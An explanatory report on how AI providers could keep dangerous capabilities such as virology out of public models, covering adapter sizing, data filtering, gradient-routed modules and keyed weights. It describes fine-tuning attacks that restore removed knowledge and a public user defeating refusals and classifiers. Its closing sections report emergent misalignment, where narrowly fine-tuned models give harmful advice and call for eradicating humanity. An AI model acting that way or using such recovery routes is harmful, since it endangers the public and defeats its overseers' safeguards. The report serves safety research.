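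Take two adapters that both start with a loss of 3 bits and finish with a test loss of 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 71% for the right answer:

- The first adapter's losses on successive examples are 3 and 1, then 0.5 from there on. Its EDL is 2.5 + 0.5 = 3 bits.
- The second adapter's losses are 3, 3, 2.8, 2.4, 1.8, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6, then 0.5 from there on. Its EDL is 2.5 + 2.5 + 2.3 + 1.9 + 1.3 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 11.6 bits.

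A test before and after training would give the same result for both models, although the second had to learn almost four times as much information.

The first curve can fall so fast because one example may show a capable model what the user wants. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" has several correct answers, including "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem". If the model assigns equal probability to eight kinds of answer, one example can resolve 3 bits of uncertainty without teaching it any arithmetic.

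### How EDL grows with more data

The two cases also differ in how EDL changes with the size of the training set. Each row in the table below is a separate training run on the curves above, and the final test loss is the next value on the curve.

| Training examples | First adapter: total EDL | First adapter: per example | Second adapter: total EDL | Second adapter: per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
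| 1 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.50 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 0.38 | 11.6 | 1.45 |
| 16 | 3.0 | 0.19 | 11.6 | 0.73 |

With elicitation, EDL per example falls from the start, since the first examples produce most of the improvement. With teaching, it can rise before it falls, because a skill may have many parts and the model can't apply the skill to new questions until it has seen most of them. If a task has ten equally common parts, a learner needs about 29 random examples on average to see every part once.

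Donoway and colleagues summarise several checks from companion experiments on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and a model trained on simple stories. When they shuffled the answers, EDL dropped to nearly zero, as it should, because memorising random answers doesn't help with new questions. In another experiment, they taught a model a skill such as multiplication, then measured a task that needed it. The task now looked like elicitation instead of teaching, and the information it required fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This is the best evidence for the method, because the researchers had taught the model the skill themselves.

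*Bits That Count* (2026) reports the same contrast on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance.

EDL has no universal cut-off and depends on the optimiser and its settings, so a provider would have to compare the virology adapter with adapters trained in the same way on tasks where it already knows whether training adds the capability or unlocks it. The theory so far covers only training on worked examples. Loss can also drop early because the model is learning the required answer format rather than the skill, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

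A broad test set can hide a rare skill. If training lowers the loss on virology questions by 2 bits and these make up 1% of the test, the average loss falls by only 0.02 bits. The provider should therefore measure EDL on virology questions alone.

### An adapter of thirteen numbers

Another approach is to limit the adapter's size and measure how much of the improvement remains. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., 2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. An S-shaped logistic curve fitted the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered across tasks, model sizes and model families.

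Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, designed an adapter called TinyLoRA for this range. It builds the update out of the strongest directions already in each weight matrix:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W, and the P matrices contain fixed random numbers. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, and many weight matrices can share them. TinyLoRA can therefore have as few as one trainable parameter.

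Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward for correct ones. They report these scores (%) for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics:

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
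| About 7.6 billion (full fine-tuning) | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

On average, training 13 parameters produced 66% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training 196 produced 87%. The scores in the first and last rows come from another team's paper, so differences in testing could account for part of the gains. The GSM8K gain is particularly unclear because the untrained model's score is 76% in the text of the paper, which would make the gain 15 points instead of about 4.

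Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, as much as 26 characters of plain text, which is too little to write out the one-digit multiplication table. The random matrices contain no mathematics either, so nearly everything the model needed must have been in the backbone. Morris and colleagues suggest that the backbone already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed the model's style, perhaps by making it write longer solutions.

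Their comparison with Llama fits this explanation. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and Llama models barely improved when fewer than five parameters were trained. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, though differences in architecture could also matter. They tested the models only on mathematics.

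*Neural Thickets* describes a way to adapt a pretrained model to a task without gradient training. The method makes many random changes to the model's weights, keeps the versions that score best on the task and combines their answers by voting. On large models, it was competitive with standard reinforcement learning. Picking the best of a thousand random versions supplies only about 10 bits of information about the task, which also suggests that the backbone could already almost do the task.

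### Small adapters can also teach

This argument applies only to LoRA adapters that are small compared with the information in the task. Most adapters are too large for this, though even a large one is tiny compared with its backbone.

Thinking Machines cites earlier work which found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter after long training. At that rate, a rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters could hold 6 million bits. Text usually has a loss of around 1 bit per token, so the laboratory's 5,000 annotated sequencing reports, at 200 tokens each, contain about 1 million bits, and the adapter would have room to memorise them all. These figures are rough, because the 2-bit estimate comes from artificial data and learning a general skill can take much less space than memorising every example.

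Donoway and colleagues find that when a model has to learn something new, adapters begin to fall behind full fine-tuning once EDL exceeds about 1 bit per trained parameter. This gives another estimate of how much new, generalisable information a rank-1 adapter could absorb, roughly 3 million bits. When training only elicits a capability the model already has, the threshold is lower, at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter. They have no theory that explains either value.

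The random-network experiment by Dubiński and colleagues shows that an adapter can add a new capability, since their teacher's adapter learned a mapping that could not have appeared in any backbone's pretraining data. The network's 420 parameters take up 6,720 bits at 16 bits each, which would fit easily into a rank-1 adapter but not into TinyLoRA's 208 bits.

The number of parameters needed to unlock a skill the backbone already has also depends on how the developer trains the model. When Morris and colleagues trained the same backbone on worked solutions instead of rewards, 13 parameters raised GSM8K accuracy only to 83%, compared with 91% for reinforcement learning. They attribute the gap to the many irrelevant details in worked solutions, which the model can't distinguish from the relevant ones and so tries to learn too. A reward carries very little information, but all of it concerns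 whether the answer was right.

*Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) finds that the adapter size a task needs also depends on how the worked solutions are written. It compares several styles of reasoning for the same mathematics problems, using LoRA adapters of 20 or 30 different sizes on two Gemma models. Better reasoning chains let a smaller adapter learn the task. A provider therefore cannot conclude from a large adapter alone that the backbone lacked the skill, because the training text may have been poor.

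### When LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues, became the standard reference for LoRA's limits. It found that LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning when training used very large datasets, as pretraining does, but preserved more of the backbone's existing capabilities.

Thinking Machines later tested adapters from rank 1 to rank 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning if it covered all the layers and had enough capacity for the data. Adapters with too little capacity still learned, but more slowly.

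Where the adapter was placed had a large effect. On Llama 3.1 8B, an adapter with 250 million parameters on the attention matrices alone did worse than one with 240 million on the feed-forward layers. LoRA's performance also dropped more than full fine-tuning's with large batches, whatever the adapter's rank.

In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines had expected this from an estimate of how much information the rewards provide. Training on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each gives about 320,000 rewards. If each reward provides at most 1 bit, the model has at most about 320,000 bits to learn, roughly a tenth of the number of adapter parameters.

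If the laboratory's adapter performs as well as full fine-tuning would, the provider knows only that the adapter was big enough. If it performs worse, the task may contain a lot of new information, but the provider should first rule out poor adapter placement and large batch sizes as causes.

The objection to inferring elicitation from an adapter's small size holds for ordinary adapters but is much weaker for updates of a few hundred bits. It still has some force there, because a short instruction can combine old skills into a procedure the model has never used. Whether that counts as a new capability is partly a matter of definition, but the answer makes little difference to premise 4. That premise also requires that the backbone cannot gain the capability easily, and a 26-byte update is very easy to store and copy.

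### The Master Key study

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) improved models' reasoning without training them. Their Master Key Hypothesis holds that a capability corresponds to a direction in a model's internal state, and that a simple linear map can translate this direction for use in another model. Their method, called UNLOCK, has three steps:

1. They run the same questions through two versions of a source model, one that shows the capability and one that doesn't, and work out the typical difference between their internal states at each layer. The versions can be a base model and its post-trained successor, or a single model with and without an instruction to reason step by step.
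2. They run questions through the source model and the target model and fit a linear map between their internal states.
3. They pass the difference through the map and add the result to the target's internal state at every layer while it answers.

The transfer between two Gemma 2 models is the most revealing. The smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, solved 5.8% of GSM8K problems when asked for the answer directly and 13.3% when asked to reason step by step. Adding its reasoning direction to the 9-billion-parameter model raised that model's score from 3.0% to 60.1%. The smaller model solved too few problems to have plausibly supplied this ability, so the larger model must have had it already. Asking the larger model to reason step by step, without adding the direction, raised its score to 66.6%.

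In the opposite direction, the method raised the smaller model's score only from 5.8% to 9.5%. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that UNLOCK can bring out a dormant capability but cannot add a new one.

They also transferred the effects of mathematical post-training, which are harder to obtain by prompting. A direction from Qwen3-4B raised the Qwen3-14B base model's score on AGIEval Math from 61.1% to 71.3%. The post-trained 14B model scored 67.8%, but that is a weak baseline, because the post-trained 4B model scored 75.6% on the same test. In one setting, the method lowered the 14B model's score on another mathematics test from 34.7% to 31.5%.

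The study is good evidence that these backbones had more reasoning ability than they usually showed. It is weaker evidence that a failed transfer means the capability is absent, because the linear map might be poor. A successful vector also doesn't always reveal a latent skill. The vector that Dubiński and colleagues trained for their random network partly reproduced a mapping the backbone could not have known. But they trained it on examples of the task, whereas UNLOCK takes its direction from another model.

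The tests covered only reasoning and mathematics. A direction that makes a model reason more carefully wouldn't supply facts about a virus that were missing from its pretraining data, but it could help the public assistant make better use of the virology in that data.

### Training on the model's own answers

A provider can also test for elicitation by withholding the correct answers. The post *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, describes a method in which the model labels the training examples itself. Its labels from one round serve as examples in the next, and the procedure makes them logically consistent. Fine-tuning on these labels recovered 91% to 99% of the improvement from fine-tuning on correct labels. Since nobody gave the model the correct answers, nearly all the improvement must have come from what it already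 knew.

Those results used about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, correct labels gave better results, probably because the larger runs also taught the models something new. Training an adapter can therefore unlock an existing skill at first and add new capability later. Whether the laboratory's adapter adds its capability or unlocks it may depend on how long the provider trained it.

The provider could have its backbone label the laboratory's sequencing output, then train the backbone on those labels. If this brought the backbone close to the adapter's performance, premise 4 would be false. If it didn't, the provider still couldn't be sure the backbone lacked the skill, because a better elicitation method might reveal it. A backbone pretrained without virology texts would reduce this uncertainty, since the provider would know what material the model had never seen.

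## Backbones trained without the capability

The most direct way to make premise 4 true is to keep virology out of the backbone's pretraining data. The provider trains the backbone on everything else, then trains a separate module on virology and runs it only for the laboratory. This is difficult because the provider has to find the virology in an enormous amount of text, and a backbone trained on general biology will still learn something about viruses.

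### Filtering the pretraining data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their pipeline flags documents using a list of specialist terms, and a small classifier can then review the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. They filtered the main pretraining data with the list alone, which removed 8.42% of documents. For some models, they also applied the classifier to the data for the final training stage, which cut the share removed there from 9.36% to 4.96%. The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed material and showed no loss on unrelated tests.

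Filters remove some harmless documents and miss some hazardous ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

Filtering also produces only one set of capabilities per training run, so serving several groups of users this way requires pretraining many models, which is expensive. A cheaper option is to pretrain one filtered backbone, freeze it and train a LoRA adapter on each restricted subject. This is ordinary LoRA with a more carefully chosen backbone. Training isolation still holds, and the provider now has reason to believe that the backbone lacks the restricted skill.

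### Gradient-routed auxiliary modules

Roland and colleagues propose doing everything in one pretraining run. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), trains on all the text but controls which weights learn from which part of it. It builds on gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024). The developer blocks or rescales gradients according to a label on the data to control which parts of the network each example can change.

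GRAM adds a small module for each restricted subject to every feed-forward layer. The layer's output is

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

E₁ is the large core module, and E₂ to E_N are the auxiliary modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. Labels on the text, rather than a learned router, determine which modules run during training, and the provider chooses which modules run afterwards. To serve the public, the provider turns off the virology module by setting its m to 0.

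The training rules depend on the batch:

- For a batch of general text, the core module runs and all the shared weights learn. With probability p_cr, one randomly chosen auxiliary module also runs and learns.
- For a batch of virology, the core module and the virology module run together. The virology module always learns, but the shared weights learn only with probability p_as.

In GRAM's main experiment, p_as was 0.5, so about half of the virology batches also changed the shared weights, although Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains the method as if those weights were always frozen on virology text. GRAM therefore does not provide training isolation as Huang and Singh define it, whereas LoRA on a filtered backbone does. Whether the public model learned much virology as a result has to be measured.

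### Compute ratio

Roland and colleagues express performance as a compute ratio. They first train a baseline model on all the data and record its loss on each subject as training proceeds. Suppose that the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and that a filtered model finishes with a virology loss that the baseline had already reached at step 6,000. The filtered model's compute ratio on virology is 0.6. In general,

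CR = L⁻¹(ℓ) / L⁻¹(ℓ_baseline)

where ℓ is the model's final loss, ℓ_baseline is the baseline's, and L⁻¹ converts a loss into the step at which the baseline reached it. To make the conversion, they fit a smooth curve, L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α), to the baseline's recorded losses. A model that beats the baseline scores above 1.

A good public model should score near 1 on general text and as low as possible on the restricted subjects. But a low ratio can correspond to a small difference in loss, because loss falls slowly late in training. If α is 0.1 and s₀ is 0, a model with a ratio of 0.6 has a loss only about 5% higher than the baseline's. That model has learned less virology than the baseline, but still a fair amount.

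The ratio makes the effect of GRAM's settings visible. These are scores on a collection of children's stories, where the restricted "subjects" were topics such as alien encounters:

| Text | Shared weights never learn from restricted text (p_as = 0) | Shared weights always learn from it (p_as = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Restricted topic, module on | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Restricted topic, module off | 0.69 | 0.89 |
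| Restricted topic, module off, after fine-tuning on it | 0.78 | 0.97 |

More sharing improves every capability, including the one the provider wants to remove, so a provider mainly worried about dangerous virology would choose a low value of p_as and accept a weaker model.

The other setting, p_cr, protects the laboratory's general performance. With p_cr at 0, the auxiliary modules are never trained on general text, and turning one on lowered the score on general stories from 0.98 to 0.87. At values between 0.4 and 0.8, the score was about 0.93 with or without a module. At 1, the core had come to depend on having an auxiliary module on, and its score dropped to 0.79 when all of them were off.

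### Four restricted subjects in one model

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's specialised code. They compared five capability profiles, one with none of the four subjects and four with one subject each.

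Filtering required a separate model for every profile. The LoRA comparison used a backbone trained on the general data alone, with one adapter per subject, and mixed general text into the adapters' training. Each adapter had the same number of parameters as a GRAM module. That number, 49.2 million, corresponds to a rank of about 128 on the feed-forward matrices.

GRAM and LoRA both came close to filtering's results on general text, on the subjects the profile kept and on those it removed, using a fifth of the training compute. With the relevant module on, GRAM scored about 0.98 on virology and LoRA about 0.95.

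In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave GRAM's modules the two-matrix form of LoRA, and trained small feed-forward modules the way they had trained the LoRA adapters. The shape of the modules made little difference to the results, which depended on whether the researchers trained the modules during pretraining or afterwards.

The conditions also favoured LoRA, because each adapter had more parameters than its subject had tokens, so capacity was not a constraint. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that low-rank adapters might fall behind with more data or longer training. A virology collection of several billion tokens would be a harder test.

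The experiment on children's stories, with a model of 26 million parameters, shows what removal amounts to in figures:

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA on a filtered backbone | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

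Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen, because a story about aliens has much in common with other stories. LoRA scored lower on removed topics partly because the model was weaker overall, since it also scored lower on general stories.

MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about restricted material it has already learned. A little fine-tuning undid nearly all of the unlearning, which suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights.

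### How much training brings the skill back

To test whether a model could regain a removed subject from little data, Roland and colleagues limited a simulated attacker to about half a million tokens of text. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, this was 1.3% of the baseline's training data on each subject. The attacker could go through the text up to 200 times and keep the best result. Filtered models, GRAM and LoRA resisted recovery to a similar degree, while MaxEnt's effect mostly disappeared.

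Half a million tokens is a small amount of fine-tuning data. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text. The safeguards added after pretraining that they tested for comparison failed after at most a tenth as much fine-tuning.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning it takes to fully recover a removed capability. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia while removing biology, then fine-tuned it on biology until it matched an unfiltered model. This took 13 million tokens after RMU, a standard unlearning method, and 85 million after removing only the articles classified as biology. It took 92 million after a stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science, and the same number after their own version of gradient routing.

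Ninety-two million tokens is about as much text as 700 long books. A provider can stop a customer from uploading that much virology to train an adapter, so filtering supports premise 4 on a hosted service. The support is weaker if the provider publishes the backbone, because a determined group could collect the scientific literature and train the model on it.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance by a search tool. This needs no training, so it is easier than fine-tuning the model. Circuit breaking, which trains the model to scramble its internal state on harmful subjects, helped against this. None of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

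A commenter on the LessWrong version of the GRAM announcement by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues defends filtering against this objection. The commenter argues that a developer running the model on its own servers can inspect the documents in the prompt and intervene before the model gives dangerous instructions, and that rebuilding the missing knowledge in the prompt takes extra computation. Both points seem right for a hosted model, though the first depends on monitoring, and removing the capability was supposed to make such safeguards less important.

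### When half of the labels are missing

Filtering removes only the virology that the provider has identified. The backbone learns the rest from the general data, and an adapter trained later can't correct this.

Roland and colleagues tested this problem by removing the labels from half of the training data for a 400-million-parameter model. They treated the unlabelled text as general text for filtering and LoRA, and ran and updated every module on it for GRAM. With all the auxiliary modules off, the compute ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. GRAM was only slightly weaker on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99 for the other two, so general weakness explains little of the gap.

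The proposed explanation is absorption. According to Cloud and colleagues, training on labelled virology first creates useful features in the virology module. Those features then help the model predict unlabelled virology text. This leaves less error to correct, so training is less likely to build the same features in the shared weights.

A model with two weights shows the mechanism. Let its output be (c + a)x, where c is a shared weight and a belongs to the virology module. Both start at 0, and the correct output for a virology example with x = 1 is 1. Suppose the labelled examples, which update only a, have raised it to 0.8. An unlabelled example now produces an error of 0.2. If both weights learn from it at the same rate, each rises by 0.1, giving c = 0.1 and a = 0.9. Deleting the module then leaves an output of 0.1. Under filtering or LoRA, no module is running when the backbone trains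 on the unlabelled example, so c has to rise to 1.

In this example, the unlabelled text changes both weights equally. In real networks, it may change the module more than the other weights. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and reserved a small part of each layer for Spanish. Unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the reserved part, although the training rules didn't require this. Spanish also leaked less into the other weights as they increased the model's size from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

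Other evidence suggests that the labels don't have to cover the whole subject. Cloud and colleagues took 20 tokens connected with virology, such as "influenza" and "pathogens", and confined what a 0.7-billion-parameter model learned from them to a few neurons. Deleting those neurons badly damaged the model's general performance, so they repaired it with a little ordinary training and then retrained it on two virology documents. Its loss was still 0.182 higher than the original model's on biology text, but only 0.032 higher on general text. Excluding the 20 tokens from the calculation lowered the biology figure only slightly, to 0.171.

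Absorption also predicts that the module must be running while the model trains on unlabelled text. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues found that DEMix, an older design that runs only one expert per layer at a time, failed to remove a topic unless every example had a label.

Still, nobody has tested the explanation directly in GRAM, as Roland and colleagues concede. They also had to shrink the auxiliary modules to 1.25% of the usual feed-forward width to get good results. And in their experiment the missing labels were unrelated to the text's content, whereas a real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of virology, such as a passage in an article about farming. The Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues is more reassuring here because it used labels from a real content classifier. Their method kept more general knowledge than filtering did for the same amount of forgetting,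 and needed about 6% more computing to reach a given level of general performance.

### Turning on several modules

A biosecurity laboratory might need cybersecurity capabilities as well as virology ones. Four modules that work in any combination give 16 capability profiles from one training run, whereas filtering would take 16 runs.

Roland and colleagues compared models with only the virology module on and with all four modules on. GRAM's virology score stayed the same, even though it had never been trained with all the modules running. LoRA's scores fell in every category when several adapters ran together, as one would expect when separately trained adapters interact. The researchers don't have a clear explanation for GRAM's advantage. Until someone finds one, a provider using LoRA would do better to train an extra adapter for each combination that customers need, as in the Union method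 of Jayaraman and colleagues.

### Larger models

Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters to see whether these results depend on size. They used more text for larger models and kept the combined amount of text on the four restricted subjects equal to 1% of the general data. GRAM and LoRA gave results close to those of filtering at every size. As model size increased, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell, and fine-tuning recovered less of the missing performance.

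They suggest that a small model improves on virology papers mainly by learning ordinary English, which it can learn equally well from the general data. A larger baseline learns the English and then facts about viruses, which a filtered model cannot learn from other text.

The fall in recovery is weaker evidence than it seems, because the attacker's data stayed at half a million tokens as the models grew. That is about a fifth of the virology tokens the 50-million-parameter baseline was trained on, but only about 0.2% of those the largest baseline was trained on. An attacker whose resources grew with the model might recover more. The two largest sizes also had only one training run each.

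The compute ratio can also fall while the danger grows. Roland and colleagues caution in their summary of the work that larger models are still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The larger models have fallen further behind only because the baseline has improved faster. A provider deciding whether the public assistant could help someone modify a virus needs to know how much the assistant can do, which the ratio does not measure.

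GRAM's results depend on implementation details. At 5 billion parameters, it did unexpectedly well on the subjects it kept, which the researchers trace to a change in how they combined gradients from small batches before each update. In the earlier runs, gradients from general text had reached the auxiliary modules and diluted what the modules learned about their own subjects. Correcting this in a 200-million-parameter model raised the score on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11, while the score on removed subjects hardly changed (0.70 and 0.69).

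### What the experiments leave open

No filter can cleanly separate subjects that overlap, and GRAM has the same difficulty. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology, as Cloud and colleagues note, so a model might work out the rest from textbooks. If the provider removed the textbooks too, its public assistant could not help a nurse or a biology student.

The GRAM experiments also measure only how well a model predicts text. When the virology module is off, the loss rises mainly on specialist words such as "latency" and "viral", while common words are unaffected. This is good evidence that the module holds knowledge of the subject, but a provider can't infer from it whether the public model could answer a virologist's question or plan an experiment. *Deep Ignorance* did test its models on questions, but the models were modest, trained only until the unfiltered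 one got about half of the multiple-choice questions right.

After pretraining, commercial assistants are also trained to follow instructions and to prefer answers that people rate highly. Roland and colleagues do not know whether this training would strengthen or weaken the separation. A provider would have to decide which modules to leave on during this stage, and conversations that touch on virology could bring some virology knowledge back into the shared weights. Anthropic says it has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

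### Public and private capabilities in one released model

GRAM and LoRA keep a capability from the public by withholding weights. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) instead describes tiered language models, whose weights are all published but can be rearranged using a secret key. The models behave normally as released. The key lists pairs of attention heads and pairs of neurons to swap between layers, and making these swaps gives the model additional capabilities.

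Swapping parts between layers changes what a network computes, even though the parameter values stay the same. If the first layer adds 1 and the second doubles the result, an input of 3 gives 8. With the two operations swapped, it gives 7.

The key affects about 5% of the parameters. During pretraining, the model learns general text in both arrangements, but the swappable weights learn only through the keyed one. The public arrangement therefore learns to rely on the other 95%. The developer then freezes that 95% and trains the swappable weights on private data in the keyed arrangement, minimising

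L = L_private + βR

where R measures how far the public model's predictions have drifted from what they were before, and β sets how heavily the drift counts.

In a 650-million-parameter model, the keyed arrangement learned Spanish while the public one did not improve. A smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies with the key and recalled none without it. The larger model's key is about 13 kilobytes, compared with 11 megabytes for a similarly useful LoRA adapter. Running the keyed arrangement at every twentieth pretraining step adds about 5% to the compute.

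The researchers then attacked the model that had memorised the biographies. Fine-tuning the public arrangement on half of them revealed none of the others, and applying up to 90% of the key produced almost no correct answers. These results are encouraging, but unrelated facts about invented people are easy to protect, because learning one doesn't help with the next. Knowledge of a subject such as virology is more connected, so half of the training data might be enough to recover much of the rest. El Feghali and colleagues also found that a simple test could partly identify the swappable weights by their size, and they offer no proof of security.

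The method satisfies the premises less well than an adapter on a filtered backbone does. The private training changes weights that the public model also uses, so premise 1 fails, and only the penalty R keeps the public model's behaviour from changing. Every copy also contains the capability, so the developer cannot withdraw the capability if the key leaks, whereas a GRAM model downloaded without its virology module has no virology capability to unlock.

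### Access tiers in current products

Developers already offer different levels of access without changing the model's knowledge. El Feghali and colleagues cite two 2026 examples, OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cyber defence and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which developers reserve some capabilities for authorised users. Anthropic describes its safeguards as training the model to refuse harmful requests and using classifiers to screen inputs and outputs.

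If a developer sells one model at two tiers by relaxing refusals and classifiers for vetted customers, a vetted laboratory and the public run the same weights. The safeguards control the model's behaviour but do not separate its capabilities, so a member of the public who defeats them gets the same virology capability as the laboratory. If the public model's virology module had been removed, that person would get only what the backbone picked up from other subjects.

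A developer can apply tiers of this kind to a model it has already trained, and can tighten or relax them without pretraining again. Removing a subject from the backbone requires deciding what is dangerous before pretraining, the most expensive stage of training. A provider could also combine the two approaches by running classifiers on a filtered backbone to detect virology that users supply in their prompts.

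## How narrow training spreads within the adapted model

Removing virology from the backbone and running the virology adapter only for the laboratory both protect the other deployments, but neither limits how the adapter changes the laboratory's own model. Since 2025, researchers have studied how narrow training affects a model's other behaviour, mostly by training models on one narrow kind of harmful data and then asking them about something else.

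### Insecure code and eight questions

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known result in 2025, and *Nature* published it in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and called for the eradication of humanity. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not show the effect.

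Their main test has eight open-ended questions, none of which mentions code. The model answers each question many times, and a second language model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, give the original rates of misaligned answers as about 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model that Betley and colleagues trained with a rank-32 LoRA adapter.

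Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave misaligned models a standard test of compliance with harmful requests and saw no strong effect. The models mainly gave harmful answers to harmless questions. A provider that checks only whether the laboratory's model still refuses dangerous requests could therefore miss the misalignment.

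### One direction is enough

Turner and colleagues followed up in 2025 with *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They wrote new training sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, and produced emergent misalignment in models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They found that a single rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough to cause it.

A rank-1 adapter always shifts a layer's output along the same line, and the input determines only the shift's size and sign. Shifting one layer's output this way can therefore change a model's answers on many subjects. An adapter this small is unlikely to encode misbehavior separately for each subject, so the frozen layers after it more likely already respond to that direction with a general change in character.

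Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B using 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky and a safe answer. They trained rank-1 and rank-32 adapters, alternating between the risky and the safe answers. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and further training on risky answers did not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a realigned model could become misaligned again. They argue that existing demonstrations may overstate how robust emergent misalignment is. Their evidence casts more doubt on claims of easy recovery than on emergent misalignment itself, which they produced with both adapters.

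### Why training finds the broad solution

A model can fit a set of bad medical answers by learning to give bad advice only about medicine, or by learning to give bad advice on any subject. The training data contain only medical questions, so both solutions fit.

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues argue that training prefers the broad solution because it reaches a lower loss and is more efficient and stable. A model with two trainable weights illustrates the efficiency argument. Let its tendency to give bad advice be

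s = a + bm

The weight a acts on every question. The weight b acts through m, a feature that is 0.5 for medical questions and 0 for all others. Training on medical questions alone pushes s towards 1 for them. There are many ways to get there:

| Solution | a | b | Size of the change | s on medical questions | s on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely broad | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
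| Purely narrow | 0 | 2 | 2.00 | 1 | 0 |
| Found by gradient descent from zero | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.8 |

The purely narrow solution needs the largest change because the feature that distinguishes medical questions is weak. Gradient descent raises a twice as fast as b, so non-medical questions get 80% of the effect even though the training data contained none.

In a real model, the equivalent of *a* is a direction that the backbone already uses. OpenAI researchers found such a direction in GPT-4o and called it a misaligned persona. It existed before the harmful fine-tuning, and strengthening or weakening it changed how the model behaved. An adapter that adds to this direction can make bad medical answers more likely without creating a new direction, but it also affects every other conversation in which the direction matters.

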